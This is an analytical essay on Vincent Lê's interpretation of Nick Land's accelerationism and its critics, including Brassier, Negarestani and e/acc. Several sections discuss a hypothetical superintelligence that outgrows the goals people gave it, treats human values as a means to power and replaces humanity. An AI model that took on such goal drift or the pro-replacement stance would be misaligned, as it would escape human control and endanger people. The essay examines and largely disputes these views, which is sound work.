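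The strength of this reply depends on how much competition there is. A clip-maker with dangerous rivals already has a reason to keep growing, because growth serves its goal, and it can check that its copies have the same goal. Selection therefore need not remove that goal. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which would face very little such selection. The reply is strongest where many machines compete, their copies vary and nobody can enforce a truce. But it is a prediction about populations of machines, and it gives no reason to think that a single machine would reason its way out of its goal.

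### What follows for AI risk

Bostrom fears that people will give a superintelligence the wrong goal and that it will keep that goal. But if they managed to give it the right one, its reasons for protecting that goal would work in their favour. If Lê's stronger claim is right, people could specify human values perfectly and still not secure them, because the machine would come to treat those values as a means to power. In his summary of the thesis for ADM+S, Lê says this raises the stakes of building AGI, since people may be overestimating their ability to steer it.

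If the goal in the illustration were human welfare instead of paperclips, a machine with the right values would spend nine periods gaining capacity and then use it to help people. The machine Lê describes would look just as promising for those nine periods, but would then keep growing. Bostrom similarly warns that machines that cooperate only because it is useful may stop when their circumstances change. But he can still hope for a machine whose final goal is to help people. On Lê's stronger view, such a machine would not last, so whether anyone built a superintelligence at all would matter far more. If competition is the real danger, careful work on values would still be worth doing, but people would also have to limit the competition.

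Developers might also fail to give a machine human values in the first place. A model trained to behave well in the situations they had thought of might behave differently in others because it had never fully acquired those values. Solving that problem would not solve Lê's, because the machine he describes has the goal people gave it and then outgrows it.

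## Does Lê think people should welcome machine successors?

An AGI that outgrew human values might leave people with no say in the future, or with no future at all, and Land would welcome it. Lê has been explaining why since about 2016, but he has said much less about whether he would welcome it too. In 2018 he wanted people to fight the economic system that Land expects to replace them. In his later conversation with Land, he says that academics often ask whether he is for all this, and that he tends to dismiss the question.

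Others share Land's enthusiasm. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* surveys thinkers who expect the human era to end soon and do not regard this as a catastrophe. One familiar reason for this view is the damage people do to the planet and to other species, whereas Land's reason is that human beings get in the way of knowledge.

### Two kinds of extinction

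According to Lê's 2018 paper, Land expects self-improving machines to take over and get rid of people, because people slow them down by using them for human purposes. Land wants people to let this happen and even to hurry it along.

In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), Brassier also uses extinction to imagine a world without people, but he starts from the forecast that the sun will die, along with all life in the solar system, and that dark energy will eventually tear apart matter everywhere. He argues that thinking about this makes thought itself look like one more perishable object in a world that will carry on without it. He calls nihilism a "speculative opportunity", meaning that people can learn something from the meaninglessness of the universe and needn't treat it as an illness to recover from.

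Brassier relies on science here because it corrects itself. Einstein showed that Newton's picture was incomplete, and someone will probably show the same of Einstein's. Each correction reveals a gap between human concepts and the world, and no theory ever closes it. Land had less patience with physicists, who he thought were always claiming that their work was nearly complete.

Land's account of extinction has implications for what people should do, while Brassier's doesn't, because no politician or company will bring about the death of the sun. Lê presents this as a choice between science and politics, but it also exposes a weakness in Land's case. If people can learn from astronomy that the universe does not revolve around them, they can learn it without dying, and the wish to deflate human self-importance is no reason to hasten extinction. Land could reply that astronomers still think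 in human concepts, and that only another kind of mind could get beyond them. But that is a reason to want the machine to exist, not yet a reason to want people gone.

### Brassier's two charges

Brassier set out his disagreement with Land in a talk at Goldsmiths, University of London, in 2010. His first objection is that Land leaves himself no way of knowing what matter is like. Brassier thinks Land avoided this problem by asking whether a theory intensified the process it described instead of whether it was true. On his reading, philosophy then became a question of what to do, and Land's answer was to speed up capitalism.

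The second charge is that capitalism does little to help anyone escape human self-importance. Brassier said in a 2009 interview that the global economy, however impersonal it looks, depends on the ordinary psychology of traders, managers, workers and shoppers. In the 2010 talk he added that Land could not claim to be merely using these people for his own ends, since in practice he was on their side and served their greed, whatever he hoped would come of it.

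This is a fair criticism of the people Land associates with, but it is weaker as a claim about where capitalism is going. An economy that runs on human wants could still produce something nobody wanted, just as drivers who all want to get home can produce a traffic jam. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land calls mankind the "temporary host" of the process, not its master. Brassier would say that the host is indispensable. Whether it is depends on how much of the trading, managing and other work machines can take over, and nobody can settle that by examining the motives of the people who do it now.

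### Lê's verdict in 2018

Lê accepts Brassier's critique of capitalism, though he says it needs more detail to be adequate. He objects that Brassier then abandons politics for science, an objection he takes from two other former associates of Land's. The cultural theorist Mark Fisher thought that contemplating extinction wasn't enough, and that people needed a practical way, such as art, to loosen their ordinary picture of themselves. Negarestani argued that Brassier trusted science to coexist peacefully with capitalism, when capitalism was in fact profiting from science.

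Negarestani's point is more useful. A drug company has more reason to study an illness common among people who can pay than one common among people who can't, so money affects which truths people discover. Lê mentions in a footnote that Brassier himself, in a 2004 essay, entertained a similar idea of Land's, that science depends on the accumulation of capital. If it does, a philosopher who relies on science has good reason to care who pays for it.

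The 2018 paper therefore calls for fighting capitalism. Lê labels this a "Landian rejoinder", an odd name for resisting what Land most admires, since it takes from Land only the idea that philosophy has to act as well as think. The call also lacks detail, because Negarestani does not describe the politics he has in mind and Lê says he doesn't have the space to. Even so, the paper gives no reason to think that Lê looked forward to being replaced.

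In a final footnote, Lê considers whether Brassier had already answered him. In 2014 Brassier defended what he called Prometheanism, the view that there is no fixed limit to what people can achieve or to how far they can transform themselves and their world. Lê thinks this is still mainly a theory of knowledge, because Brassier claims that people who understood themselves could remake the world for rational ends but doesn't explain how they would get the power to do it. In *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, O'Sullivan discusses Brassier and Negarestani together as accelerationists inspired by Land. In their version of accelerationism, people might eventually become unrecognisable, but through changes they made to themselves for reasons they could defend.

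### The defence of 2019

A year later Lê defended Land on the same subject where he had sided with Land's critics. Negarestani had objected that capitalism is not the final form of history, because people who reason together can adopt new rules for their society. Lê replies that Land never thought capitalism had reached its final form, since it constantly destroys its own firms and methods to make room for better ones. Land says it survives only through its "inventiveness in ways to kill itself".

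This misses Negarestani's point. When streaming services put video shops out of business, profit was still the test of who won. Negarestani was asking whether people could choose a different test. Land answers that anyone who overrules the market runs into the calculation problem, the argument that planners can't tell what resources are worth without market prices. That is a serious objection to abolishing prices, but a much weaker one to laws that limit what people may do for profit, such as the bans on child labour that many countries have passed while keeping markets that work.

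Lê seems to have known that the defence was limited, since he allows in a footnote that a different critique would succeed. He doesn't say which critique, but he may have meant the one he had accepted from Brassier the year before. If so, the two papers are compatible.

In his other relevant objection, Negarestani agrees that all life will end but denies that this determines what anyone should think or value. If the needs of living things don't dictate the aims of thought, neither does their death. A nihilist who thinks extinction settles the worth of human reason has therefore found a purpose in nature after all, which Negarestani calls an "aborted nihilism".

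Lê traces the objection to the belief that reasoners set their own norms. He rejects that belief elsewhere in the article, arguing that every norm they set already commits them to pursuing intelligence. Even if he is right, the argument at most supports welcoming the replacement of people by something more intelligent, not extinction in general. An intelligence that valued its own growth above everything would have good reason to dread the end of the universe, because it could not grow any further. It would also have reason to dread a human extinction that left no machines behind.

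### Terrorists, investors and Land

The 2026 Aeon essay is about two groups who want neither of these things. The first is white supremacists. Lê begins with a warning from Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's security agency, who named accelerationists among the country's terrorist threats in August 2024. He also begins with the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. The killer's manifesto had a section on accelerationism, by which he meant provoking a crisis that would end in a white state.

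The second group is the effective accelerationists, or e/acc. Two pseudonymous Twitter users started the movement in 2022, and the investor Marc Andreessen became its best-known supporter. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the movement's founders worried that a technology industry afraid of the future would never produce anything very useful, and they called for more ideas, growth and competition. Andreessen writes in his 2023 manifesto that the union of technology and capital "serves us" and is perhaps the most pro-human thing there is.

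In his Aeon essay, Lê writes that "both have it wrong." As a reading of Land, this is hard to dispute. Lê points out that Land has no interest in preserving any human population, white or otherwise, and Land certainly does not expect the machines to work for people. But Andreessen could misunderstand Land and still be right about technology. To show that Andreessen is wrong about technology, Lê needs the argument from his doctoral thesis that an AGI might abandon the goals people gave it.

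The e/acc programme is vulnerable to the best version of that argument, which concerns competition. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes the movement's basic idea as speeding up AGI by any means necessary while preventing any party or government from controlling the process. Under those conditions, machines that spent effort serving people would be most likely to lose out to machines that didn't. The article argues that anyone who takes AGI seriously and wants this is in effect working for human extinction, but that many supporters don't take it seriously and use it as a political badge. This seems a better criticism of e/acc than its disloyalty to Land.

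Near the end of the essay, Lê writes that Land finds the prospect of a world without people joyous, and that all people can contribute to it is to "simply get out of the way". The second claim is most naturally read as Land's view rather than Lê's own advice. Lê doesn't explicitly attribute it to Land, but the two sentences before it describe what Land feels and is committed to. Lê does not go on to disagree, though, and a reader could easily mistake the 
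claim for his own.

In *Future?* (2026), the journalist Denyse O'Leary, writing for Mind Matters, a site that defends human exceptionalism, treats the essay as a useful exposure of the dark motives behind talk of a technological utopia. Two people who commented on Lê's announcement of the essay praised it, one calling it terrifying and the other calling its account of Land "terrifyingly cogent". None of the three seems to have thought Lê was recruiting. Hurst, writing about the launch of Lê's book, reports that Andreessen ordered a copy and calls Lê a "superspreader" of Land's ideas, though a person can spread ideas without holding them.

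### "But are you for this?"

Lê gives his own views more freely in the second part of his conversation with Land. He says the question academics keep asking him is "not really the point" for critical philosophy in Kant's tradition. This is a surprising use of Kant, who wrote a second *Critique* about what people ought to do. Lê and Land even discuss that book a few minutes later.

Lê is more definite that people can't stop the process, though they can speed it up or slow it down through politics. His reason is his account of capitalism, which he defines by two features. The first is that competing producers have to put most of their profits into better means of production, so improving the means becomes an end in itself. The second is that competition reveals which improvements are real. Lê thinks anything with goals does this to some degree, and that the industrial economy of the last few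 centuries is only the fullest example.

Land is less sure. He says that most societies, above all China, have been good at holding capitalism back, and that confidence in its eventual victory is "in some sense deluded". Lê replies that containment is only the most extreme form of slowing down, and adds, "I still trust the plan." In context this sounds like a prediction that capitalism will win, though the wording is friendlier than a prediction needs to be, and it may be a joke.

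The prediction depends on a shift between two meanings of "capitalism". In the broad sense, a squirrel that stores nuts or a student who learns to type is taking part in it, and perhaps no intelligent creature could avoid it. But if anything replaces humanity, it will be the modern economy and its machines, and Lê has not shown that those are inescapable. His picture of the track also concedes more than he seems to intend, because a train can stop without leaving its track, and the passengers may reasonably feel that they have got what they wanted.

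Lê then describes politics as "the friendly AI project", using an older name for attempts to build machines that will be good for people. If capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence, he says, then social democracy and fascism are attempts to control it, and communism is an attempt to switch it off. He wonders whether corporate ownership of the state would be a fourth such project, but Land says it would speed capitalism up instead. The comparison is a poor guide to policy because it groups pension laws with dictatorships. It also doesn't settle whether such projects are worth supporting, though people who want friendly AI generally think they are.

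In the same conversation, Lê compares all this to predestination, which he had read about for his thesis on Augustine. He says he remembers Calvin only vaguely, but as he recalls, Calvin held that people cannot change where they are going but can choose how they feel about it. If that is right, "are you for this?" is one of the few questions people are free to answer under Lê's theory.

Lê has come to think that people cannot escape capitalism in his broad sense, which makes the victory he hoped for in 2018 look impossible. He also thinks that an AGI might reject human goals, and that people are vain to suppose only they can choose their own. These views don't amount to saying that people should be glad to be replaced. He also doesn't say whether people should use what power they have to slow things down, either in the conversation or in the thesis summary.

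### If the universe does not care

Land's enthusiasm often seems to rest on the inference that because human values belong to one species on one planet and are not built into the universe, their loss is no reason to resist whatever comes next. Some philosophers would dispute the premise, but even if it is true, the conclusion does not follow. A woman with pneumonia has reason to take antibiotics even though her recovery has no cosmic importance and she will die eventually anyway. Similarly, the sun's death in about five billion years is no reason for humanity to accept its end now.

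The universe's indifference also gives nobody a reason to welcome the machines. If human values don't matter because nature doesn't endorse them, then neither do intelligence, growth and the knowledge of reality. Negarestani makes the general point in his 2025 TripleAmpersand polemic. He accepts that processes larger than people carry them along, but denies that those processes can serve as reasons.

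An antihumanist could argue from something people already care about instead of appealing to the universe. Most people would think badly of a man who wanted a disease cured only if someone from his own village cured it. Preferring one's own species might be the same fault on a larger scale. If a machine could understand the world far better than any person, then anyone who really values knowledge should want it to exist, and perhaps should make way for it as older scientists make way for younger ones. Lê gives Land a similar motive in the Aeon essay, where Land is committed to knowing the real rather than to improving human life.

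I think this is a good reason to want such a machine, but a poor one to accept extinction. New scientists can replace older ones without killing them. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving people where they are. It might not leave them there, but that would be a reason to fear it. The argument also depends on knowledge being worth having no matter who has it. If knowledge, a human value, can deserve to outlive humanity, an antihumanist has to explain why other human values, such as kindness, can't.

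There is also little reason to expect that people would get knowledge in return. In his introduction to accelerationism, Land says that the process has no meaning apart from its own expansion: "It grows in order to grow." Such a process might produce a great deal of knowledge, or only the knowledge that helped it grow. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* calls accelerationism "far too optimistic" for a related reason, that it assumes history is heading towards a goal.

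Negarestani offers a different way to welcome machine minds. He treats "human" as a status that anything able to give and respond to reasons could acquire, whatever it is made of. People would then owe such a machine recognition and would have no right to enslave it. Presumably the machine would owe them the same. On this view, people could welcome their successors without having to disappear, but they would be safe only from machines that cared about their obligations.
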